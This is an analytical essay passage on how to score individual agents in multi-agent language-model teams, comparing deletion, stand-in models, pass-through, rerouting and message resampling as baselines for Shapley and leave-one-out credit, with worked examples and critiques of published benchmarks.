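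For some users, this dependence is useful. An engineer responsible for keeping the trading system online wants to know which failures would stop it, and the trader's veto shows that losing the trader would. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that another model could do the trader's job equally well, if none is ready to take over. Lu and colleagues likewise conclude that deletion is good at isolating structural bottlenecks.

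This argument supports leave-one-out scores better than it supports Shapley values. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of agents already present, so the trader's effect on an empty team counts as much as its effect on a team missing only the trader. But an engineer has little reason to plan for losing six of seven agents as carefully as for losing one. Deletion also exaggerates the damage if the real system would retry the failed call or switch to a backup.

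Users who want to compare the remaining agents can keep the indispensable one in every coalition, as Lu and colleagues did in one of their checks. In the example where all runnable coalitions have a Sharpe ratio of 1, each analyst and each outlook agent would then score 0.167 instead of 0.060, and the trader would get no score.

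## The case for a stand-in: silent, random or weaker agents

Keeping the trader in every coalition leaves it without a score. A researcher who wants to score the trader too can replace it with a substitute, which might do nothing, act at random, or be a weaker model with the same instructions.

The main advantage of replacing absent agents with stand-ins is that the researcher can run every coalition and measure what it earns. HiveMind assigns zero to 79 of its 128 coalitions without running them, and those zeros alone can put the trader far ahead of the other agents.

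A stand-in also keeps the team's structure the same. Each message slot still has a message in it, each tool still has an agent to use it, and the orchestrator assigns work to the same roles. When Lu and colleagues replace an agent's model with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, they keep the agent's role, prompt and tools. They note that the score then depends on which replacement they chose.

That dependence gives the score a clear meaning, which is how much better the agent is than this substitute. Baseball statisticians similarly rate players by how many more wins they add than a replacement any team could easily hire. A developer who pays for an expensive model as the reviewer may want this number if the alternative is a cheaper model in that role.

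But a coalition that runs can still lack a usable value. If the trader's stand-in does nothing and the team starts with cash, the team never trades, and the Sharpe ratio again requires dividing by zero. A silent stand-in for a coder submits no program and fails every task. So replacing an agent that produces the team's output with a silent stand-in gives much the same result as deleting it.

### Motionless and random players in games

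Substitutes for absent agents are older than teams of language models and come from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Jiang and colleagues cite work from 2001 onwards that compares a team's reward with the reward the team gets after removing an agent or "clamping" its contribution (holding it at a fixed value).

In 2021, Heuillet and colleagues computed Shapley values with three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying a randomly chosen player who was present. (They give no rule for copying when nobody is present.) They used two games:

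- Predator-prey: three predators chase one prey. They earn rewards for catching it and lose some for hitting obstacles or leaving the screen.
- Harvest: six agents collect apples on a small map. If they take all the apples from a tree, it stops producing more.

For each agent, they sampled 1,000 coalitions and played one episode with the agent and one without it. This took about ten hours on a desktop processor for five Harvest agents. When the three predators were equally fast, the sampled scores differed from the exact Shapley values by 5% on average. When the predators had different speeds, the faster ones scored higher and caught the prey more often.

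The agents' scores made sense relative to one another with each substitute, but their sizes varied a lot between substitutes. In Harvest, the scores from a substitute that did nothing and one that copied another player were 73.1 reward units apart on average. The scores from acting at random and copying another player were only 20.5 units apart, so those from doing nothing and acting at random must be between about 53 and 94 units apart. The whole team earned around 450 units.

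Heuillet and colleagues call doing nothing the most "faithful" method, because it keeps random, unwanted penalties out of the scores. They argue that randomly moving players disturb the game by hitting borders and stripping trees. They attribute the lower Shapley values from the other two substitutes to the resulting penalties, which reduce the team's reward in most coalitions.

This explanation conflicts with the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). No agent is absent from the full team, so v(N) is the same for every substitute. Lower scores under random play therefore imply a higher v(∅), which means that a team of random players earns more than a motionless team, not less.

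Suppose the real team earns 450, a motionless team earns 0, and a random team does enough damage to earn −50. The real agents' scores would then add up to 450 with motionless stand-ins and 500 with random ones, so harmful stand-ins would make the real agents look better.

Random players might earn more than motionless ones in Harvest because they walk into some apples as they wander. The reported gaps suggest that they do surprisingly well. If each of five agents scores at least 53 units less when absent agents are replaced by random players rather than motionless ones, the random team earns at least 260 units more than the motionless team, which is over half of the trained team's reward. This estimate is rough because sampled scores need not add up exactly.

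A motionless stand-in is therefore not clearly more faithful than a random one. If a motionless team earns nothing, Shapley values computed with motionless stand-ins divide the team's whole reward among the agents. With random stand-ins, they divide only the reward beyond what a randomly moving team would earn, which may better measure what the agents learned.

Heuillet and colleagues compared a motionless stand-in with actual removal in Harvest. Agent 5, which they saw wandering around without picking apples, scored close to zero with motionless stand-ins. When they removed it from the map, the team still earned about 450 and the other agents' scores hardly changed. The two baselines agree here, but they are most likely to agree when the agent contributes nothing. A motionless stand-in for a productive agent might block the others' way, which a removed agent can't do.

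### When random stand-ins vote

Random stand-ins can also move credit between agents without changing the total. In an invented example, three agents answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and their errors are independent. Agent A is right 80% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. A silent stand-in abstains, and a coin toss breaks any tie, while a random stand-in votes by coin toss.

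| Agents present | Stand-ins abstain | Stand-ins toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B or C alone | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A with B or C | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| **Shapley value of A** | **0.181** | **0.148** |
| **Shapley value of B and of C** | **0.031** | **0.048** |

Two coin-tossers can outvote a single real agent. This lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points when that agent is A, but by only 5 when it is B or C, because A is more accurate. A's Shapley value therefore falls, and those of B and C rise.

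A alone is right more often than the whole team (0.80 compared with 0.744), so the developer should drop B and C. The coin-tossers also obscure this. The difference is visible with abstaining stand-ins, but with random ones A seems to do worse without B and C.

### Weaker models in every seat

A weaker model can stand in for an absent agent and take part in the work without acting at random. Yang and colleagues use this baseline in CapaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks in seven areas, including online shopping, theorem proving and robot control. The players are the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of one agent. The prompts for the shopping tasks describe these modules as four agents working together, so the setup resembles a team.

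With Llama3-8B as the default in each module, every test model requires running 16 combinations. Yang and colleagues chose Llama3-8B because it is open and easy to run, and because its moderate success rates make it possible to see what a better model adds.

The scores add up to the test model's gain over the default. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, on the robot cooperation tasks:

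| Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Sum of scores | Reward, all Llama3-8B | Reward, all Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.114 | 0.388 | 0.319 | 0.017 | 0.838 | 8.85% | 92.63% |

The two rewards differ by 83.78 percentage points, which matches the sum. No module gets credit for the 8.85% that Llama3-8B scores without Claude.

The default's success rate varies greatly between tasks. Llama3-8B scores 58.70% on navigation planning (drawing up travel itineraries) but only 0.98% on operating system tasks, so comparing Shapley values across tasks is risky. Claude's reasoning has a Shapley value of 0.458 on operating system tasks and only 0.030 on navigation. Reasoning may still matter a lot for navigation, because the low value shows only that Claude's reasoning adds little to what Llama3-8B can already do there.

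A smaller model can also be the stronger one. On ticket ordering, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 1.59%, compared with 19.94% for the default with 8 billion. The larger model's action module had a Shapley score of −0.275. This negative score means that the smaller model does the same job better, whereas under deletion it would mean that the team would do better without the agent.

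Yang and colleagues also checked whether the Shapley values reflect how well a model does each job. They took 2,180 single steps from algebra problems that an agent had solved, gave them to the test models, and had another language model grade the answers. Across the test models, the correlation between grades and Shapley values was 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. This supports using the values as a measure of skill, although the sample contains no steps from failed attempts, where weak planning or reasoning might matter most.

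### Changing the default model

If the scores measure improvement over Llama3-8B, a different default should change them. Yang and colleagues tested this on the robot cooperation tasks by changing the default to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The sizes of the scores changed. To see whether the rankings changed too, they checked whether the same model in every pair of test models scored higher with both defaults.

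| Module | Pairs with the same order | Count, if there were 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 91.67% | 33 |
| Action | 86.11% | 31 |
| Planning | 72.22% | 26 |
| Reflection | 58.33% | 21 |

The paper reports re-running seven test models, which would make 21 pairs, but that number of pairs can't produce these percentages. They fit 36 pairs, the number for nine models. The paper also reports an overall agreement of 85.18%, but the four percentages average 77.1%, or 83.3% if reflection is left out.

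Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs. Agreement is therefore strong for reasoning and action, moderate for planning, and close to chance for reflection. Reflection scores on these tasks lie between −0.012 and 0.017 with the original default, so small random differences could easily reorder the models.

The test covers one change of default on one type of task, and it compares different models in the same module. A developer usually wants to compare the agents in a team, for example to learn whether the planner or the reasoner contributes more. They can't learn that from high agreement about which model is the best planner.

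### Upgrades instead of absences

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, present the same experiments under a new name, ShapleyFlow. The players are now "upgrades" from a shared baseline. A coalition is a set of modules that run on the test model while the rest stay on Llama3-8B, and its value is the gain over the baseline:

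v(S) = Perf(S) − Perf(∅)

where Perf is the success rate. This makes v(∅) zero without changing any score. In the solver and checker example, setting the empty team's value to zero raised both scores, because the other coalitions kept their values. ShapleyFlow subtracts the same amount from every coalition, so all the marginal contributions stay the same.

The CapaBench paper describes v(S) as the agent's performance when only the modules in S are active, although Llama3-8B is running the others. ShapleyFlow instead describes a module's score as the expected gain from upgrading it, which is what the experiments measure. No module is absent under this description, so the researcher doesn't have to defend Llama3-8B as a model of absence. But the score then doesn't measure what a module is worth compared with having no such module.

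ShapleyFlow is less careful about the change of default. Yang and colleagues repeat the overall figure of 85.18% but leave out the 58.33% for reflection. They conclude that the rankings of components are highly consistent, although the test compared rankings of models.

The paper gives all 16 success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems, from 21.6% with no upgrades to 84.4% with four. We can use these to calculate how many percentage points each upgrade adds when it comes first, when it comes last, and on average over all orders.

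| Module upgraded to Claude | First upgrade | Shapley value | Last upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −3.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning | 16.4 | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| Action | 37.2 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | 3.1 | 6.4 |

Upgrading only the planning module lowers the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, which the paper mistakenly calls an improvement. The difference is only 8 problems, so it may be chance. Or Llama3-8B may be unable to follow Claude's plans well, in which case the planning score depends partly on the stand-ins' ability to use a good plan. All four upgrades add more when they come last, with Claude already running the other modules, than when they come first.

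This matters when developers use the scores to choose models. ShapleyFlow recommends the highest-scoring model for each module, even if this means combining four different models. The recommended combination beat the best single model in four of the seven areas and equalled it in two. The largest improvement was in online shopping, from 37.50% to 43.31%. In mathematics, however, the combination solved 83.80% of the problems, less than the 86.60% that Qwen2.5-32B solved when used in all four modules.

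The baseline may explain the failure in mathematics. Each model earned its scores in workflows that it shared only with Llama3-8B. For mathematics, a different model scored highest in each of the four modules, and none of the scored coalitions contained two of these models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendation is a heuristic and may not find the best combination.

### Silence as a message

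In a game, "do nothing" is a legal move, but language-model teams have no standard equivalent. If an agent sends an empty message instead, the other agents may draw conclusions from it.

The reflection module in CapaBench shows how this could happen. On some of the operating system tasks, it runs only when the last command has failed. The reasoning module's prompt for the shopping tasks lists "reflection information (if any)" among its inputs. If the operating system tasks use the same format, an empty slot normally means that nothing went wrong. A silent stand-in would also leave the slot empty after a failure, and the reasoning module might carry on as if the command had worked. The score for reflection would then include the harm from this false signal as well as the value of good advice.

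A researcher could instead have the stand-in output a message that no reflection is available. This removes the false signal, but the reasoning module never sees such a message in normal use and may respond by checking for errors itself. It would then be doing part of the reflection module's work, which would lower the reflection module's score.

A weaker model avoids the problem of silence because it writes a normal message when the other agents expect one, but that message may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues object that every re-run can change what later agents read and how they respond. This applies to stand-ins even though the wiring is fixed. If a weak planner misdirects the coder, the team may do worse than it would with no plan, and the real planner then gets credit for avoiding a mistake that only its substitute made.

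### A default that goes out of date

Llama3-8B was already small when Yang and colleagues chose it, and it is now far behind current models. An outdated default makes the scores less useful for choosing models, since few developers in 2026 are deciding between a current model and Llama3-8B.

An old default may also become so weak relative to the tasks that replacing any one module with it makes every run fail. Only the full coalition then succeeds, so all four modules get the same score, as the planner, coder and reviewer did under strict deletion.

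A low success rate for the default doesn't prove that this has happened. Llama3-8B, the default, solved only one of the 102 operating system tasks, yet Claude's scores on those tasks range from −0.008 for reflection to 0.458 for reasoning. The default evidently did some of the jobs well enough for Claude to succeed in the others.

Replacing the default makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones. If a new default earned 50% on robot cooperation instead of 8.85%, Claude's scores would add up to about 0.43 instead of 0.84. The researcher can calculate this total from two success rates, but working out how much each module's score drops requires rerunning 15 of the 16 combinations for every test model.

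An open default at least lets other researchers reproduce the old scores, because anyone with a copy of Llama3-8B can keep running it. GPT-3.5-turbo is available only through OpenAI, so a benchmark that uses it as the default depends on OpenAI continuing to offer the same version.

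## The case for letting others cover: pass-through and rerouting

When someone leaves a working team, the others usually skip that person's step or a colleague takes it on. Managers seldom bring in a deliberately weaker replacement. The argument for pass-through and rerouting is that a fair score compares the full team with the team after it has skipped or reassigned the absent agent's work. Deletion can stall the team and credit the absent agent with all the lost output, while a stand-in may introduce a model from outside the team. Pass-through and rerouting use only what the team already has, so they don't depend on an outside default that could go out of date.

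### Sending the work past the gap

If an editor is absent under pass-through, the next agent gets the unedited draft. If the proofreader after it is also absent, the draft skips both. The developer should also change the label in the next agent's prompt, since a model given a raw draft labeled "edited version" may not look for mistakes. If the absent agent has several inputs, as HiveMind's trader does, the developer also needs a rule for which ones to forward.

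Pass-through works best when input and output have the same form. *ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score the operations that prepare data for machine learning, such as filling in missing values or rescaling numbers. Every operation turns one dataset into another, so a mock operation that "performs nothing over the data" can fill any empty position, and the next operation can still run. Its variant of the Shapley value scores each operation separately at each position, because order matters. On one medical dataset, the same three operations gave an accuracy of 0.743 in one order and 0.717 in another.

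Editors, summarizers and reviewers that correct a text have the same property, since an edited draft is still a draft. *SHARP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes modules from agent harnesses (the prompts, tools and control code around a model) and defines removal separately for each module. Removing a summarizer means keeping the full history, while removing a search tool means taking away the tool, its instructions and the agent's access to it.

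The next agent then has more to read, and a summarizer's score includes the effect of that extra reading. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) tested an agent without the component that condenses its logs. Removing it added hundreds of lines to the prompt in each cycle. Another version had no judge to check finished work, so the agent stopped whenever it claimed to be done. Both versions fell below the full agent's 89% success rate, though each ran only once on 35 tasks.

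A planner's input and output look different, but a task can serve as a one-step plan. *HALO* (2025) removed its planning agent this way, and the average score across tests of programming, general knowledge and mathematics fell by 11.3 points. Letting the user's question bypass the agent that rewrites it lowered the score by 5.3 points.

A coder has no such equivalent, because the plan it receives doesn't run as a program. If the next step is an automatic test, the team fails every time, and pass-through gives the same result as deletion. If the next agent is a reviewer with permission to edit, it may cover for the coder by writing the program itself. The baseline has then become rerouting, although no one chose it.

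### What a safety filter is worth

Pass-through suits a safety filter because without the filter, every answer goes out unchecked. The filter's leave-one-out score is the harm it stops minus the good work it blocks. In an invented example, a team produces 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful. The filter blocks 15 harmful answers and 30 good ones. If each good answer adds 1 point and each harmful one subtracts 10, the filter scores 15 × 10 − 30 = 120 points. If each harmful answer subtracts only 1 point, the filter scores −15.

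A researcher who counted only good answers would give the filter −30. If the researcher deleted the filter and left no route around it, no answers would go out, and the filter would score 900 points, mostly for delivering answers that other agents wrote.

### Giving the role to a colleague

For rerouting, the researcher has to name a substitute for the absent agent in every coalition, including those where the first choice is absent too. The substitute needs the absent agent's role prompt, tools and permissions, and the messages that agent would have read, and it still has to do its own job.

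An agent can cover for an absent colleague only if it has the necessary tools. In the teams that Lu and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, all four workers have the same tools, so any of them can do an absent colleague's searches. On WorkBench, only the calendar coordinator has the calendar tools. If the coordinator is deleted, which Lu and colleagues call agent ablation, no other worker can book a meeting, and the orchestrator can't help because it has no tools that act on the environment. Agent ablation therefore allows some covering on BrowseComp-Plus but none for calendar tasks on WorkBench.

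The choice of heir matters most when the agents run on different models, because the score then includes the difference between the absent agent's model and the heir's. If all the agents share one model, rerouting changes only who does what. An agent on a weak model could get a negative score because an heir on a stronger model takes over its role, even though the team needs that role.

The heir also has more to keep track of. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, choose the right skill for a task from a list. They were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Much of the drop came from similarity between skills. Accuracy was 100% with 20 clearly different skills, but 18–30% lower with ten skills and ten lookalikes. Five roles are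 few by this standard, but an agent that is both tester and reviewer might still confuse the two jobs.

Under rerouting, another agent does the absent agent's job, so the score measures what the team gains from having a separate agent do it. In the invented team of a planner, a coder and a reviewer, the reviewer's leave-one-out score was 0.20 under pass-through and 0.05 under rerouting. The 0.15 difference is the value of having a colleague do the review when the reviewer is absent.

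The difference between pass-through and rerouting is clearest for a useless role. Suppose an agent writes a status report that nobody reads. Skipping the report changes nothing, so the agent scores zero under pass-through. Under rerouting, a colleague has to write the report, and if the distraction lowers the team's success rate by 3 points, the agent scores +3. A developer who relied on the rerouting score would keep a role that the team should drop.

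### One model in every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tests how much a team gains from having separate agents by having a single agent carry out entire workflows in one conversation. At each step, the system adds the next role's prompt to the conversation, and the same model answers with everything so far in view.

The paper compares the two arrangements on workflows from two automatic design programs, AFlow and OneFlow. These are the scores with GPT-4o mini in every role:

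| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

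Separate agents did clearly better than a single agent only with some of AFlow's workflows, and by at most 3.7 points. OneFlow's workflows did equally well or slightly better with one agent. Li got similar results by putting three or four roles into a single model call, which changed accuracy by between −2 and +4 points and cut token use by 54% on average. However, Li's programming test checked only whether the code had valid syntax, so it is weak evidence that the programs were equally good.

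Rerouted scores reveal little about individual agents in teams like these. Leave-one-out scores will be close to zero, while Shapley values will be large but nearly equal, as in the invented team. If AFlow's HotpotQA workflow consisted of three interchangeable agents and an empty team scored zero, each agent would get about 24 points, although dividing the work among them adds only 3.7 points to what one of them achieves alone. The choice of formula matters more in a case from Jiang and colleagues, where one agent's credit fell from 3.0 under their Shapley estimate to zero under leave-one-out because the others could supply what it contributed.

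The comparison applies to teams that share a model and work in sequence. Li lists arrangements that a single agent can't reproduce faithfully, including debates, independent attempts at the same task and agents with private information. A single agent that argues both sides of a debate, for example, knows each side's reasoning in advance. For teams arranged in these ways, a rerouted score includes the value of the agents' independence, which may be why the developer used several agents.

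### PublicAgent's orchestrator

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) tested how well a team performed when its orchestrator covered for a missing specialist. The team answers questions about public data, such as which area in Washington has the most electric cars. Under the orchestrator, four specialists clarify the question, find a dataset, analyze it and write a report. The researchers removed one specialist at a time, "keeping the orchestrator to fill the gap". They did this with five models and 50 questions, and a separate language model compared the full team's reports with the reduced team's.

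Teams without the analysis agent lost 76–100% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and teams without the discovery agent, which finds the dataset, lost 79.5–98%. These are leave-one-out results. Shapley values would require testing all 16 subsets of the specialists and scoring each report instead of counting wins. The empty team would be the orchestrator working alone.

A win rate also doesn't show how much quality dropped, because a slightly worse report and an empty one both count as losses. Montazeri and colleagues do report that removing the analysis or discovery agent often caused complete failure, while removing either of the other two agents mostly lowered quality. They count 243–280 complete failures, but five models and 50 questions give only 250 reports per removal, so it is unclear what they counted.

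One result from Montazeri and colleagues points the other way. With GPT-4o mini, the full team won only 42% of comparisons on factual consistency against the team without an analysis agent. A win rate below 50% means the reduced team did better on this criterion, perhaps because a report with less analysis has fewer chances to contradict itself. Montazeri and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the model depends heavily on the analysis agent for its facts.

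The orchestrator's poor results seem to conflict with the finding that one agent can play every role. The difference is probably due to what an agent receives when it takes over a role. The single agent in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* gets each role's prompt and tools when it needs them. Montazeri and colleagues don't specify whether their orchestrator gets the absent agent's prompt or tools. In the full team, only the analysis agent can run code, so an orchestrator without that ability would have to write about data it couldn't analyze with code.

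Montazeri and colleagues instead argue that specialists are valuable because a single model handling every stage has problems such as diluted attention. *Flow-of-Action* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why removing any one agent lowered accuracy in a team that looks for the causes of system faults. A researcher would need to run the orchestrator with and without the absent agent's prompt and tools to tell whether performance drops because the orchestrator is overloaded or because it lacks that prompt and those tools.

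### Few published scores use these baselines

Published ablation studies often bypass a component, but few studies compute Shapley values for language-model agents under pass-through or rerouting. Lu and colleagues compare baselines but include neither of these. Gao and colleagues come close to pass-through for some modules, but instead of computing Shapley values, they score each module by comparing the run without it to the median of all such runs.

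Results from OpenHands, a harness with 27 removable modules, show how much the rest of a system can compensate for missing modules. OpenHands solved 29.4% of a sample of general assistant tasks with all its modules, 35.0% with 24 removed, and only 14.4% with all 27 removed.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) is the closest method to rerouting that computes actual Shapley values, but it scores tools instead of agents. It runs the same agent with different subsets of its tools, and the agent has to work with the tools that remain. For the request to calculate (5+6)×3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. *AgentSHAP* values each subset by how close in meaning the agent's answer is to its answer with all tools, so the scores show how much a tool changes the answer, not whether the answer is right.

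### When the others improvise

The obvious objection to both baselines is that the same agent scores lower when its teammates are better at covering for it. *Magentic-One* (2024) gives examples from a team that browses the web, reads files and writes code. When the agents that write and run code were absent, the file reader read through a program and predicted its output. When the file reader was absent, the others looked for an online PDF viewer. Removing a worker still reduced performance by 21–39%, but the loss would have been larger without these workarounds.

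Defenders of these baselines can reply that this is the effect a manager would see. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for the file reader needs to know how this team would do without it, including any workarounds. The reply is convincing for that decision, but it doesn't justify using the score to rate the file reader's skill or compare it with agents in other teams.

A manager who dropped an agent permanently would rewrite the prompts and give its tools to other agents, and the team would probably do better than one that discovers the gap in the middle of a task. So even for the manager, rerouting with a proper handover may be a better test than improvisation. If the agent is only temporarily unavailable, the unprepared team is the better comparison.

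Covering also takes extra work, which success rates don't measure. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) calls this extra work a "compensation tax". When an agent had another way to reach the answer, cutting its information made it work more but did not reduce its accuracy. The same can happen when another agent takes over a job. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026), removing the automatic planner for exploring an area means the orchestrator has to assign the exploration routes itself, on top of its other work. If v(S) counts only success, an agent whose teammates can always cover for it gets a leave-one-out score of zero, even if they need twice the tokens and time.

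## The case for leaving the team intact: resampled messages, traces and judges

Removing an agent from the team lowers its score if its teammates cover for it and raises its score if they get confused without it. This happens because the remaining agents read different input and respond to it. Some researchers therefore avoid running a reduced team. They swap one of the agent's messages for another it could have written, trace how its statements contributed to the final answer, or ask a language model to estimate what would have happened without it.

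### Swapping one message for another

Resampling keeps every agent in place and measures how good one message was compared with others that the same agent might have written at that moment. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues do this with a method called C3, which works in four steps:

1. Run the team normally and record everything that the agents read and write.
2. Go back to the point just before one agent's message, and have that agent write several alternatives from the same input.
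3. Put each alternative into the record and let the later agents finish the task, several times per alternative.
4. Average the results for each alternative, and subtract the average result of the other alternatives.

With n alternatives and equally many continuations of each, the credit of message j is

Aⱼ = Qⱼ − (sum of the other Qₖ) / (n − 1)

where Qⱼ is the average result after message j. In an invented example, a planner writes four plans for one programming task, and a coder and a reviewer finish the task four times from each plan. The last column compares each plan with a blank message instead, assuming that the coder and reviewer succeed 60% of the time without a plan.

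| Plan | Average result | Resampled credit | Compared with a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.67 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +0.33 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0** | **−0.10** |

Earlier versions of the idea appeared in reinforcement learning. Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, are computed by replacing one agent's action with a fixed default. COMA, a 2018 method by Jakob Foerster and others, replaces the fixed default with an average over all the actions the agent could have taken. It relies on a critic, a trained model that predicts the reward of each action, because a physical environment is hard to return to an earlier state. C3 samples a few alternative messages, since nobody can list every message a language model might write. It can run these alternatives instead of predicting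 their results because a text record is easy to restore.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps on a team of two, in which a Reasoner plans the solution to a math problem and an Actor writes it out. They built a reference ranking of the Reasoner's alternative messages from 16 fresh continuations of each. C3's ranking, from only four continuations of each, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A critic trained on C3's runs from other problems reached 0.29, and it stayed below C3 even when trained on two or four times as many runs. Two independent references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best that could be expected. These figures leave out problems on which all the alternatives did equally well, since those have no ranking to recover.

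The rankings are much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each alternative into two halves and compared the rankings from each half. For the first agent in the chain, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. This is not because more agents necessarily add noise. The variance of a credit estimate is

σ²n² / (m(n − 1))

where m is the number of runs spent on that message and its alternatives, and σ² is the variance of the results after the same message. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and the measured noise was within 10% of it in teams of every length. What shrinks in the longest chain is the difference between the alternatives. Its first agent, the Reader, only restates the problem, and one restatement serves the other nine agents about as well as another. By the formulas in the paper, ranking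 the Reader's messages as reliably as the Reasoner's would take roughly 200 continuations per alternative instead of four.

### The offset from a blank message

Chen and colleagues' proof about null messages measures the change in what later agents read by the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a coder reads the planner's message word for word, then

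TV(normal inputs, inputs with a blank) ≥ 1 − π(blank)

where π(blank) is the probability that the planner would write a blank message by itself. A working planner practically never does, so the distance is close to 1.

The second part of the proof concerns the result. Let V be the team's expected result given what the coder reads. The offset B is the average of V with the planner's normal messages minus its average with a blank, and it satisfies

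|B| ≤ (highest V − lowest V) × TV

In the example, the offset B is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. More runs would make the estimates of both numbers more precise, but would not bring B closer to zero. Comparing plans with a blank still ranks them correctly, because the blank is the same for every plan at that point. Comparisons can mislead when the messages come from different agents or different tasks, because their offsets differ.

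When V is a success rate and TV is close to 1, the bound allows the offset B to be almost anything between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues therefore measured B on 150 math problems by blanking the Reasoner's message in a team of three. They report averages for the 75 problems where the choice of message most influenced the final answer. B averaged +0.02 on the 52 of these where the alternative messages led to different success rates, and −0.01 on the other 23. The average offset was therefore small, about one percentage point, but it varied between problems. On half of the 52 problems it lay between −0.08 and +0.19, although some of that spread is chance because each estimate comes from a limited number of runs.

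They also tried a fixed placeholder in place of the empty message and detected no difference. This is mildly reassuring for researchers choosing between the two, but the result comes from one agent's position in one math team.

### Credit that averages to zero

A defender of deletion can accept the proof and still reject the objection, because the offset B is the planner's leave-one-out score under a null message. A developer needs that score when deciding whether to keep the planner.

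Resampling cannot supply this number, because it compares an agent only with itself. If Q(a) is the expected result after message a, and the agent writes a with probability π(a), the true credit of a is Q(a) minus the agent's own average, and so

Σ π(a) × [Q(a) − average of Q] = 0

With resampling, every agent's credit averages zero on every task, whether the agent is brilliant or useless. An agent that always writes the same perfect message gets zero every time. In the example, the resampled credits show that plan 1 is better than plan 4, but they don't show that the team would do better without a planner.

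Within a single run, the credits add up to how much better the run went than the team's average. Suppose the team solves a task 50% of the time. In one run, the planner's message raises the chance of success to 75%, the coder's program raises it to 90%, and the reviewer's corrections lead to success. The credits are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.50, the run's result of 1 minus the average of 0.50. These credits take the agents only in the order in which they wrote, whereas Shapley values would average over all orders of arrival.

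Credit that averages to zero is not a drawback in training, where the aim is to make each agent write more of its better messages. Chen and colleagues trained the team of two with C3 and with two other methods, allowing 512 tokens per message. The C3 team solved 82.8% of the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with one shared score for all the messages in a run and 69.3% for one trained with a critic. With 2,048 tokens per message, the untrained team solved 88.5% and the C3 team 89.5%, so much of the gain at 512 tokens may have come from learning to fit solutions into short messages.

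C3 also saves computation by repeating only the part of the run after the message. In the longer setting, it used 37% fewer training tokens than the method with a critic.

Restoring the starting state is easy for a team that only exchanges text about a math problem. But if an agent has already sent an email or changed a database outside the record, the alternatives start from a different situation, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for such cases.

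### Reading credit off a finished run

Jiang and colleagues re-run nothing when they compute scores in *Semantic Cooperative Games*. They start from a rubric, which is a list of points that the team's answer can earn, each with a weight. A language model reads the record of the run and traces each earned point back through the statements that led to it, noting which agent made each step. This shows which sets of agents were sufficient to produce the point. If one sufficient set contains a smaller one, the method drops the larger set. The coalition value is then

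v(S) = total weight of the points for which S contains a sufficient set

and the ordinary Shapley formula divides it.

The example has five agents. A supplies a background fact and B supplies the key evidence. C rewrites B's evidence as a prompt, D summarizes the work of A and B, and E produces the scored output from B's evidence. The analysis finds two sufficient sets, {B, E} and {B, C, E}, and drops the second because B and E are sufficient without C's rewrite. B and E each get half of the credit, and A, C and D get none.

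Another of their examples shows how a redundant rewrite differs from redundant work. Three identical agents each give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them is enough, so v(S) is 14 for every coalition except the empty one. As with any exact duplicates, the Shapley value splits the credit, giving each agent 14/3, or about 4.67, while leave-one-out gives each agent zero. In the first example, C gets nothing because its rewrite depends on B's evidence and adds nothing to it, whereas each of the identical agents could have earned all 14 points alone.

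A developer who removed all three agents because of their leave-one-out scores would lose everything. The scores are correct only for the first removal, whichever agent it is. Jiang and colleagues also considered giving every role in a medical team an identical clone. The rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley scores was 0.575 in the original team and fell to zero with the clones.

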